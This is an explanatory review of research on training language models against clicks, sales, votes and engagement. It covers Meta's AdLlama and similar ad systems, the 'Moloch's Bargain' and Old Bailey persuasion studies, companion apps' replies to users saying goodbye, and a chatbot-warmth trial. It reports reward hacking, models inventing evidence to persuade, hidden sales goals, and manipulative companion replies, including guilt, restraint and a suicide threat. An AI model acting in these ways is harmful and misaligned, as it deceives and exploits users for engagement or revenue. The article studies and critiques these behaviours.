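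The models could tailor the pressure from a single sentence in the customer's message, without a stored profile. But their goal came from instructions, not from training on engagement. The customers were also invented, so the study doesn't show that anyone would have taken the voucher. Jiang, Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and others with human participants. Advisers based on GPT-4o and given a hidden objective raised the odds of participants choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, and participants still rated them as helpful.

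Outsiders can detect some exploitative sales pushes. A classifier trained for the task distinguished them from ordinary ones with 79% accuracy from the reply alone, and 83% when it also saw the customer's message. General chatbots acting as judges reached at most 62%. It was much harder to tell whether a push came from the company's instructions. When those instructions told the chatbot to hide its goal, classifiers trained on examples with openly stated goals did little better than chance. Adding examples with hidden goals to the training data helped considerably.

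### Would the proposed bounds stop it?

Kirk and colleagues don't assume that a personalised model gives people what they would endorse on reflection. Their list of risks includes dependency, reinforced biases, profiling, loss of privacy, political polarisation and unhealthy attachment, which researchers have since studied in relationship-seeking chatbots. In the 2023 paper they propose limits in three tiers, where a higher tier always overrides a lower one:

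- Tier One: the model's provider must block output that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content or threats of violence.
- Tier Two: the provider, or a company building on the model, may add restrictions and requirements of its own.
- Tier Three: users choose what they want within those limits.

Tier One would not change the two-group arithmetic, because harmful validation, such as telling a man that he should yell at his staff more often, is usually legal. Tier Three wouldn't help either if the system infers users' wishes from their approval, since the 2% approve of validation. It could help those among them who want something different on reflection, if they can write an instruction such as "tell me when I'm wrong" and the chatbot gives it priority over their later reactions.

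That leaves Tier Two, where a company might subtract a penalty c from the reward for harmful validation, using a checker that recognises such replies with probability d. Validating a gameable user then earns 1 − d·c on average. With a penalty of 2, the rule works only if the checker catches more than half of these replies. Training would also favour whichever kinds the checker misses most often. Validation is especially easy to miss when its harm depends on the person. For example, "You know your own body best" is harmless to most people but dangerous to someone who is about to stop taking essential medicine.

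An effective rule would lower the company's average reward by only 0.02 points, and the other 98% of users would notice nothing. The loss would be larger if gameable users were also heavy users. If they sent a fifth of all messages, a company that averaged reward over messages would lose 0.2 points. Tier Two is optional, so the company that would bear this loss decides whether to adopt the rule. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't settled which restrictions belong in which tier, and that a system that adapts continually to each user is hard to audit.

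Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the profile, or summarising it differently, when a question calls for correction. In the arithmetic, a chatbot that can't tell which users are gameable is back at −0.96 and does best by being candid. But the user's message may reveal the same information, as the airline customer's did. Withholding profiles can also make advice worse, because a chatbot needs a record of someone's medicines to warn them about a dangerous combination.

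A narrower limit would personalise some parts of the reward and keep others the same for everyone. In Shenfeld and colleagues' formula, a company could let each user set the weights for brevity and warmth but fix the weight on validation at the population's average. The 2% would then get candid answers in the style they like. This requires a scoring function that measures only validation, but the functions are learned from people's choices and may mix validation with warmth. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates what users' rewards share from how they differ, which could help a developer find such mixtures before deciding which weights to fix.

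## Text trained on clicks, sales and votes

A company can also train a language model on the reactions of people who never talk to it. Advertising suits this method because ad platforms already record how often they show each text and how often people click on it. Meta used the click-through rate, the share of showings that lead to a click, as the reward for AdLlama, a model that writes Facebook ads.

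### How Meta turned old ads into a reward

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for businesses that advertise on Facebook. A business writes its own ad text, and a model suggests variations that the business can use, edit or ignore. The business can run up to five versions at once, and Meta's delivery system favours the ones that do well.

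Businesses were already testing several texts of their own for the same ad before the tool existed. Their tests gave Meta's engineers about 7 million pairs of human-written ads with the same image, title and target audience but different main text. Each text had been shown at least 2,000 times, and the engineers treated the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred. A difference in click-through rate within a pair should therefore come from the wording, from chance, or from which members of the audience saw each version.

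The engineers fitted a reward model to these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. They also tried training one to predict click-through rates directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts. AdLlama then learned by reinforcement learning to maximise:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − α · length(y)

Here x is the model's input and y is the ad text it writes. The first two terms are the usual reward and drift penalty. The third subtracts α for every token, because the model otherwise tended to write overly long ads. If α were 0.01, an ad 30 tokens longer than another would need more than 0.3 extra points of reward to score higher overall.

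The reward model picked the text with more clicks per showing in only about 57% of pairs it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. This is partly because the labels are noisy. If one text has a true click-through rate of 3.3% and another 3.1%, and Facebook shows each 2,000 times, the worse text will get more clicks by chance in more than a third of such tests, so even a perfect judge would often disagree with the label.

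A weak reward model can still guide training if its errors mostly cancel out over millions of texts, but it also leaves room for reward hacking. As training went on, AdLlama's scores kept rising while its ads began to get irrelevant or repetitive. The engineers used human ratings and a second reward model to choose a version from before the decline. They had trained the second model on different data, so it was more likely to catch the first one's errors than the check that missed the V12 failure in Meta's characters.

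### The ten-week trial

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model that had only learned to imitate well-written ads. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7% (p = 0.0296), from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 13%, so the trial is reasonable evidence of a gain but weak evidence of its size.

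Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations (19.9 on average instead of 16.8), though they did not create more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But more variations also give the delivery system more to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may come from the number of texts rather than better writing.

The trial counted clicks, showings, ads and variations. It didn't measure whether the ads were accurate, or whether the people who clicked bought anything or were glad they had clicked. The engineers would have preferred to count purchases, but purchases are too rare to give a steady signal. A business sees each text before it runs and can remove false claims about its own product, but it also profits if an exaggeration brings in customers, which weakens this check. The trial shows that training on clicks produces more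 clicks. Such training rewards exaggeration whenever it attracts clicks, but the trial can't show whether AdLlama exaggerated.

### Learning from its own ads

AdLlama learned in a single round from ads that people had written. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's engineers also trained a model on its own writing. The model wrote five new titles for each of 200,000 products, and the company's shopping platform showed them to customers alongside the existing human-written titles for two weeks. Whenever a new title had a higher click-through rate than the human-written one, it became the preferred example in a training pair and the human-written title became the rejected one. Shoppers were therefore choosing the outputs that the next version would imitate, which is the kind of curation Ferbach and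 colleagues analysed.

Two weeks of clicks on one title are few, so many of these wins were luck. The engineers ran a parallel test with identical settings and weighted each pair by:

weight = 2.5 × (this title's lead ÷ the largest lead for that product) × confidence

Confidence is 1 if the title won in both tests and 0.5 otherwise. Suppose a human title gets clicks on 3.0% of showings, and two new titles get 3.3% and 3.6%. If only the first new title also wins in the parallel test, its weight is 2.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.25. The second has twice the lead but half the confidence, so its weight is also 1.25.

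Before training on clicks, the model wrote titles from a simple prompt, and their click-through rate was 9.8% lower than that of human-written titles. After training, its titles did 4.8% better than the human-written ones in a two-week test, and 1.1% better once Alibaba used them across the platform.

*INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has written descriptions for search ads since late May 2026 at Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine. The system's reward comes from a separate model that predicts whether a user will click on a description. Engineers continue training this predictor each day on the latest clicks, which now include reactions to the system's own ads. Whenever Baidu trains the writing model against the updated predictor, the model's later ads depend partly on how people reacted to its earlier ones.

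The system also has a reward for honesty. One AI judge checks that a description contains useful knowledge, and another checks every selling point against the advertiser's own page. The total reward is a weighted sum:

reward = 1 × (useful knowledge) + 2 × (matches the page) + 5 × (predicted click-through rate)

The first two scores are 0 or 1, and the paper appears to give the weights in this order. If so, raising the predicted click-through rate from 12% to 13% adds 0.05 points, while an unsupported claim subtracts 2. If the judge catches the claim, no realistic gain in clicks can make up for that loss.

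The judges also explain their objections, and the model rewrites the text. Its first draft of an ad for an electric piano offered free shipping. A judge could not find that offer on the advertiser's page, and the model removed it from the next draft. The final draft still offers a limited-time discount, although the page text printed in the paper mentions none.

| System | Descriptions that match the advertiser's page | Predicted click-through rate |
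|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with rules and examples but no click training | 56.4% | 7.1% |
| Chen and colleagues' method, applied to this task | 63.4% | 7.8% |
| Baidu's earlier system, with the same rewards but no rewriting | 72.6% | 12.3% |
| The new system | 87.2% | 12.4% |

Honesty barely reduced predicted clicks here. The last round of corrections lowered the new system's predicted click-through rate from 12.5% to 12.4%. The first row also shows that a model can make unsupported claims without any training on clicks. The accuracy figures may be too high, because the AI judge that produced them used the same instructions as the judge in training. Even so, about one description in eight failed. Baidu passes descriptions through a further filter before they run, and this filter removed all of more than 10,000 examples that people had marked as unsuitable.

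In a live test, the new system raised ad revenue by 0.74%, and the number of people using Baidu's app each day did not change significantly. The share of descriptions that human reviewers gave their top grade rose by 7 percentage points.

### Moloch's Bargain

To find out whether rewarding success makes text less honest, researchers have to inspect what a model writes before and after training. El and Zou (2025) did this with simulated audiences in *Moloch's Bargain*, their name for competitive success that reduces alignment.

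Researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for candidates, and social media posts about news stories. The models were instructed to stay true to the product description, biography or article. For each item, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on them and picked one.

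The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate whichever message the majority picked. The second, text feedback, also trains it to predict what each person said, so that it can learn which parts of a message worked. It maximises:

log π(winning message | item) + Σᵢ log π(comment i | item, both messages)

The sum covers all 20 people. The researchers then tested the models on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked each message for faults. The table gives the percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged.

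| Fault | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, picks | Qwen, picks and comments | Llama, untrained | Llama, picks | Llama, picks and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
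| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. This is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from 17 posts to 49. A 16.3% rise in harmful encouragement is about three more posts in 1,024, and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is about three more sales pitches.

The gains in success are also smaller than they sound. The "6.3% increase in sales" means simulated shoppers chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's 56.3% of the time, where equally good pitches would split 50–50. The abstract pairs this gain with a 14.0% rise in deception, but the two results come from different training methods. Llama showed that rise with the second method, whereas it made the sales gain with the first method, which raised deception by 5.7%. The election figures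 combine Llama's 4.9-point gain with increases in disinformation and populism from Qwen, whose own gain with that method was 2.4 points. Only the social media figures all come from the same model and method.

Two results don't fit the idea of a trade-off between honesty and success. Llama's social media posts became more popular with both methods but contained fewer invented figures. Qwen's sales pitches became slightly more deceptive with almost no gain in sales (50.1% and 50.5% of contests).

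El and Zou then repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Training made the messages more successful, as before, but the effect on honesty was less consistent. Misrepresentation and populism rose for both models with both training methods. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Social media disinformation rose only for Qwen with text feedback, by 77.4%, and fell in the other three cases.

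This second experiment also shows roughly how much the measurements vary by chance. The untrained models had learned from neither audience, so their rates should be about the same in both experiments. Yet untrained Qwen's rate of social media disinformation was 1.66% in one and 2.70% in the other, and untrained Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%. The published margins of error come from running the judge three times, so they leave out chance variation in the messages a model writes. By a rough calculation that treats messages as independent, Qwen's rise in social media disinformation is the only increase in the table that clearly exceeds chance. The evidence that populism and misrepresentation increased is stronger than their individual figures indicate, because both rose in every combination of model, method and audience.

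### What the judge counted

The judge's instructions define disinformation as any number, statistic or quantitative claim that does not appear in the source. In one example, an article about a bombing in Quetta reports at least 78 deaths, and the trained model's post gives the number as 80. The rule catches that error, but it would also count a true figure the model had learned elsewhere, and it would miss a false claim without a number. The instructions define populism as charged language such as "take back" or "the system is broken", which a candidate might use honestly.

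El and Zou compared the judge with human labels on 20 messages for each fault, and the two agreed on 16 to 18 of them. This shows that the judge is usually right about clear cases, but 20 messages are too few to confirm the rate of a fault that occurs in one or two messages per hundred. If the judge wrongly flagged just 1% of honest messages, those errors could account for much of the measured rate.

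### How well a simulated audience stands in for a real one

The simulated people picked between two messages and had no way to check a claim, read a review or return a faulty product. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims, which might reduce the effect. Some of the simulated people were also odd choices for an audience, since the two sample biographies in the paper belong to Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

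El and Zou ran one test with real people, in which 38 participants compared pairs of product descriptions. They preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. The statistical test treats all 925 choices as independent, although they come from 38 people judging 49 products, so the result is less certain than its tiny p-value suggests. It shows that the gain in appeal carried over to people, but not that they were drawn to false claims, which the judge found in fewer than 3% of that model's pitches.

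Simulated audiences have done less well at predicting real clicks. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) used 2,892 pairs of headlines from randomised tests on the news site Upworthy, selected because one headline had clearly won.

| Method | Winning headline predicted |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| A simple classifier based on word frequencies | 69.4% |
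| Claude Opus 5.5, asked once | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on real clicks | 86.5% |

Simulated personas did not help much. A panel built on Claude Sonnet scored 71.0% on a subset of 600 pairs, compared with 68.8% for the word-frequency classifier. The untrained Qwen model favoured headlines that ask a question, although questions reduced clicks. In one pair about Batman's mental health, both Qwen and Opus chose the question, but readers had clicked on the other headline more than four times as often.

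A model that trains on a simulated audience may therefore learn to write what the simulator rates highly, and the simulator could penalise invented claims more or less than real readers would. A company with its own click records has a much better signal. Jung and An's result suggests that such a company could train a small model to predict what attracts its readers more accurately than a leading chatbot can. This would strengthen the optimisation, whether or not the most attractive text is honest.

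### Inventing evidence to win a case

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* tests the same worry in a setting where inventions are easier to identify. Its researchers had small Qwen models play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence. A larger Qwen model played a juror and reported the probability that it would convict. After three rounds of argument, the prosecutor's reward was essentially:

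final probability of conviction − initial probability of conviction

A stubborn juror began by putting the probability of guilt at 10%. The 8-billion-parameter prosecutor raised that estimate by an average of 37 percentage points before training and 86 after it. The number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The habit of inventing claims carried over to selling houses and giving nutrition advice, tasks the models had not trained on.

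Honest tactics, such as logical argument, also tended to go with larger shifts in the juror's belief. The reward therefore neither required nor discouraged dishonesty. Not every invention was a deliberate lie. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising their own inventions, even when the researchers showed them the evidence and asked directly. Teaching the models to spot inventions almost perfectly barely changed how they argued.

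Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each kind of dishonest or coercive tactic cut their use by more than half, but training then improved the prosecutors' persuasiveness much less. Baidu's system achieved its accuracy with almost no loss of predicted clicks. One possible reason for the difference is that an advertiser's page usually offers plenty of true selling points, while a prosecutor with weak evidence may have few honest arguments to make.

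These effects are much larger than those El and Zou found, and they are easier to interpret because the evidence was fixed. But the same model acted as the juror and judged the tactics, and no people took part. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also reports strategic deception in simulated bargaining, and warns of similar risks when companies train agents to maximise financial returns.

### Advertising inside chat assistants

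The commercial systems described here write ads that appear beside posts, products or search results. In January 2026 OpenAI announced it would test ads in ChatGPT for some users in the United States. It said it would label the ads, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT says. The following month, Anthropic said its assistant, Claude, would remain ad-free.

A company with such a product could use clicks as a reward for writing the ads, as Meta does on Facebook, or for choosing which ad a user sees, which is ordinary practice in online advertising. Neither changes the assistant's answers. The company could also reward the assistant itself when users click on the ads beside its replies. The assistant would then have an incentive to steer conversations towards subjects that advertisers pay for, or to leave a question half answered so that the ad looks useful.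 None of the experiments above trained an assistant's answers on ad clicks, so they don't show whether it would learn to do this.

A label shows which text on the screen is an ad, but not what the company rewarded in training. Reading the answers may not show this either, since the classifiers that Jiang, Li and colleagues tested struggled to detect sales goals that chatbots had been instructed to hide. An auditor checking a company's promise that ads don't influence answers would need to see the reward signals and the criteria the company uses to choose between versions of its assistant.

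## Companion apps: goodbyes, attachment and wellbeing

Outsiders rarely see what a company rewarded in training, but anyone can say goodbye to a companion chatbot and record the reply. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) did this 1,200 times for *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. When a user says goodbye, the company can tell that they are about to leave. De Freitas explained in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that a company whose app earns money from engagement is tempted to use that moment to delay the departure.

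### How six apps answered a goodbye

Across three sets of real chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations. On some apps, they did so in more than half of the longest conversations.

The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the app's next reply. The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", although no ordinary users sent them. The researchers collected 200 replies per app, starting a new account or conversation each time so that nothing carried over. Two of them judged whether each reply was manipulative and almost always agreed.

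PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for these five apps. It excludes the sixth, Flourish, which gave no manipulative replies. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and the researchers included it as a contrast.

### What the replies did to people

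Three experiments with 3,458 American adults (3,300 according to the abstract) tested the effects. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie, sent a farewell, and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In the third, 1,137 other people read a single exchange with an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

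The table combines these results with the audit. The second column is the share of all replies from the five apps other than Flourish, calculated from the paper's percentages. Some replies used more than one tactic.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of app replies | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 | 45.6 |
| Hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 5.8% | 3.60 | 98 | 43.0 |
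| Restraint: the character grabs the user's arm | 5.0% | 1.59 | 63 | 73.8 |
| Pressure to answer: "Wait, what?" | 7.4% | 1.46 | 55 | 60.2 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 12.8% | 0.98 | 43 | 47.9 |
| Hurt at being abandoned: "I exist solely for you" | 7.9% | 0.93 | 42 | 70.0 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 1.2% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply did. The paper's "up to 14×" figure refers to the hook, which raised the number of messages from 0.23 to 3.60, an increase of more than 14 times the starting figure. With the hook, people sent about 3.4 more messages and stayed 82 seconds longer.

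Part of the effect may have little to do with emotion. The neutral reply wished people a peaceful day, which closes a conversation, while the hook only makes sense if the user replies. A fairer comparison would have included a harmless open question, such as what the person was doing that evening. Among 250 conversations that continued, about three quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving and 43% answered politely, including one who responded to pleas not to go by telling the chatbot to take care of itself too.

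The second experiment, with 1,160 people, is better evidence that they weren't staying for pleasure. Those who got the hook expected to enjoy continuing about as much as those who got a neutral reply (roughly 57 out of 100 in both groups), but they were more curious (68 against 51). The hook worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. These results resemble the impulsive consumption in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where people continue without gaining anything more.

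The tactics posed very different risks to a company. Restraint and hurt raised people's intention to quit by 28 and 24 points. They also made people angry, and anger helped to explain the extra messages but not the extra time, perhaps because people were writing short retorts. The hook kept people longest and had no measurable effect on their intention to quit, to complain to others or to hold the company liable. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. His participants did, however, rate it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. According to Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a later summary of the research, curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they perceive an intent to manipulate.

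These ratings came from people imagining an app, so they are weak evidence about real cancellations. If real users react the same way, a company that tracked both usage and complaints would drop the clingy replies and keep the hook.

### Training, script or imitation

The apps may have behaved this way because engagement training taught the chatbots to try to keep users from leaving, because the companies instructed them to, or because the models were imitating how people and fictional characters talk. De Freitas and colleagues leave open which explanation is correct.

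Chai's training creates a clear incentive to keep users from leaving, because its continuation label counts the last replies before a user leaves as failures. Yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps. The comparison is rough, because the apps use different models and characters, and the researchers reached Chai through a programming interface that may select replies differently from the app. Still, if engagement training were the main cause, we would expect Chai to have the highest rate.

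The table also shows that the two most common tactics in the apps, complaints about leaving too soon and hurt at being abandoned, were the two least effective in the experiment. The hook was more than twice as effective as any other tactic but appeared in only 5.8% of replies. Strong optimisation for messages after a goodbye should have produced the opposite pattern. Guilt may work better on users who have known a character for months than on people new to Jessie, and training on longer-term measures may favour it.

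Imitation fits the pattern better, because "You're leaving already?" is something hosts say to guests, and writing actions such as grabbing someone's arm between asterisks is a convention of online role-play. The researchers picked from popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so users' tastes may also have favoured clingy ones.

There is direct evidence of scripting in an app's interface, but not in chat replies. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the message that Character.AI showed people who were deleting their accounts, which warned that they would lose "the love that we shared". This was a fixed notice, so a model did not generate it. Flourish's lack of manipulative goodbyes shows that they are avoidable, but the app differs from the others in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

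A company could find out fairly easily why its own app gives guilt-inducing replies to goodbyes. It could send the same goodbyes to the same character before and after engagement training, then repeat the test without the company's instructions in the prompt. It could also check whether its reward model scores a guilt-inducing reply above a warm good night. An outsider could test whether imitation alone produces such replies by giving the character's description to an open model that had never been trained on engagement. Neither Chai nor Meta has published such a comparison.

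### Relationship-based deceptive patterns

Four exchanges with a simulated user are weak evidence about leaving a relationship that has lasted months. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who were between 18 and 25 when they began romantic relationships with chatbots. Six of the relationships had ended. Thirteen participants also shared parts of their chats.

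One woman dated a Character.AI character that another user had based on a mentally ill figure from a book. It criticised her clothes and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to break up, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a person, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship. A Replika user who had decided to delete the app said the farewell conversation made her second-guess everything.

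Another woman's AI boyfriend would "block" her during arguments, and she had to win him back. The app limited her free messages each day, and the arguments used them up quickly, so she had to pay to keep messaging and make up with him.

Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour a relationship-based deceptive pattern. They define this as an interface pattern that gets people to act in the product's interests instead of their own by exploiting their impulse to build and look after relationships. The idea also covers older tricks, such as a button that makes people feel mean for declining an offer. Like some definitions of manipulation, it doesn't require intent. It does require showing that the behaviour works against the user, and the same trait can also work in the user's favour. One participant was deeply moved when his companion said it wished it could cook for him after a bad staff meal.

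Chen and Hiniker conclude that the chatbots are designed to hold on to their users. Their evidence, which consists of chats and memories, can show that a quarrel led to a paywall but not that anyone at the company intended it to. Several participants were also dating general-purpose assistants. When one told ChatGPT he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. That looks more like a model role-playing an insecure partner than a companion company's retention strategy. The researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their relationships, so the study can't show how common such behaviour is.

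A companion app may be hard to leave even if its chatbot never pleads with users to stay. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that these relationships have no natural endpoint, and describes Replika users who felt guilty and ashamed about deleting or neglecting an account. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, found that people coped better when they chose the ending themselves and it was clearly final. Those who blamed the platform for a change and thought it was reversible got stuck in long attempts to bring the old companion back.

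### Warmth at five strengths

To find out whether an appealing companion is good for people, researchers have to vary how appealing it is and measure the effect on users. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in a randomised trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

They controlled warmth with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity while it processes text:

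steered activity = original activity + λ · v

The researchers trained v on pairs of replies to the same message. One reply in each pair sought a relationship, through humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience or signs of personal investment in the user, and the other avoided one. Adding v makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. The number λ sets how much of v is added or subtracted. The trial used Llama 3.1 70B at five values of λ, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the unaltered model) to 1 (the warmest).

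Steering a model is more complicated than writing "be warm" in its prompt, but it is harder for users to override. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race. They chatted with their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 91% of those who started finished. The researchers also randomly assigned the topic (personal matters or British policy debates) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. In a parallel study, 1,506 other people had one session and answered questions again a month later.

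The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. Points are on scales from 0 to 100, and SD stands for standard deviation.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | 95% interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points | 5.4 to 9.5 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points | 3.4 to 7.5 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points | −1.9 to 2.3 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 points | p < 0.001 |
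| Sadness when the week's chats ended | +6.0 points | p < 0.001 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 points | p = 0.042 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 points | 3.2 to 8.5 |
| Mood straight after a chat | +2.5 points | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 SD | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health after the month | +0.04 SD | −0.02 to 0.10 |

Emotional health combines depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and social health combines loneliness and social connection. Warmth made the chatbot more appealing and people more attached to it, but their emotional and social health stayed the same. The intervals rule out all but very small average effects of warmth on health in either direction.

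The appeal of the warm versions also faded. People found them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, partly because people had come to like the cold versions more. Sadness at the end of the week rose over the month, and faster with the warm versions. Most of that rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. People also came to feel less understood.

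Kirk and colleagues conclude that training on people's immediate preferences overestimates how much they will like a warm chatbot later. This is a fair criticism of much preference training, but users still preferred the warm versions after four weeks. A company that waited a month before asking its users would therefore still have chosen warmth. It would have measured the preference more accurately, but the ratings would not have shown that warmth brought no gain in health.

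Appeal, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a dose of 0.5, and people found the warmest version a little too much. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking, with the median 2025 model at a dose of about 0.28. Further training on people's preferences could therefore push models towards the dose that creates the most attachment before users object.

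### Wanting more and liking less

Because averages can hide people who respond badly, the researchers looked at how each person's liking for the chatbot and sadness at parting from it changed over the month. Both rose in 45% of participants and both fell in 18%. In 14%, liking rose while sadness fell. The remaining 23% liked the chatbot less but were sadder to part from it, a pattern the researchers compare to the early signs of dependency.

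This last pattern was more common with warm versions. The researchers express the difference as a number needed to harm:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected with warm versions − share affected with cold versions)

For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern. When people who talked to a warm version about personal matters were compared with people who talked to a cold one about policy, one more in every 11 showed it, a difference of about nine percentage points.

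"Dependency" is a strong word for a classification based only on the direction of two trends, one of them from a single weekly question about feeling sad. Everyone's sadness tended to rise towards the end of the study, and nobody received a clinical diagnosis.

Participants' behaviour at the end gave less clear evidence than what they said. They could finish at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session, but did not differ significantly overall between the warm and cold versions.

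The trial has other limits. Everyone was paid to chat for the same short time each day, so it couldn't show whether people would choose to spend longer with a warm chatbot. The health results compare warm chatbots with cold ones and don't show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one. Steering also affected sycophancy. Across a wider range of doses, from −1.5 to 1.5, scores on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% to 88.6%, so some of the appeal may have come from flattery. Finally, the models weren't trained on engagement, so the trial tests a likely product of such training and not the training itself.

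### Does companionship relieve loneliness?

Short experiments suggest that companion apps can improve wellbeing. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises work in which talking to a companion eased loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. De Freitas, whose goodbye study is critical of the apps, also led research that found these benefits. In a six-week study, students given a wellness companion reported better emotional and general wellbeing than students without one.

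Another experiment in the same review found that daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly assigned student or other peer. But the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped. For someone with a friend to text, a chatbot may be the worse choice, but many users don't have that option. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Several had given up therapy because of the cost, and others didn't want to wear out their friends with complaints. They valued having a non-judgmental listener available immediately, and many kept using the chatbot while worrying about dependency and one-sided validation.

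Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use was associated with lower wellbeing. This association was mainly accounted for by less time spent with other people. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity of use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person contact and, through that reduced contact, about 0.02 standard deviations lower wellbeing.

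That association is tiny, and it doesn't show which came first. The researchers measured later chatbot use, in-person contact and wellbeing in the same survey, so people who had lost touch with friends may have turned to chatbots afterwards. Nearly two thirds of the original users also dropped out. But unlike the steering trial, the survey followed people who had chosen a companion app and could use it as much as they liked.

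Randomly assigning people to stop using AI helps separate cause from effect. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 306 people gave up AI for 14 days and 319 gave it up for one day. Those who stopped for longer became less lonely and reported more social interaction each day, and the difference in interaction grew over the two weeks. But participants gave up every kind of AI, including tools for work, and they knew which group they were in. A similar trial that asked regular companion users to pause only their companion app would come closer to measuring how these apps affect people's social lives.

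## Safeguards: company rules, tests and laws

Companies and lawmakers are already writing rules for companion apps and for chatbots in general, although nobody yet knows how much harm companion apps do. A rule can address what a company rewards in training, how it designs the product, what the chatbot does, or what happens to users. Rules on training could prevent problems, but most rules and tests address the chatbot's behaviour, which is easier to observe.

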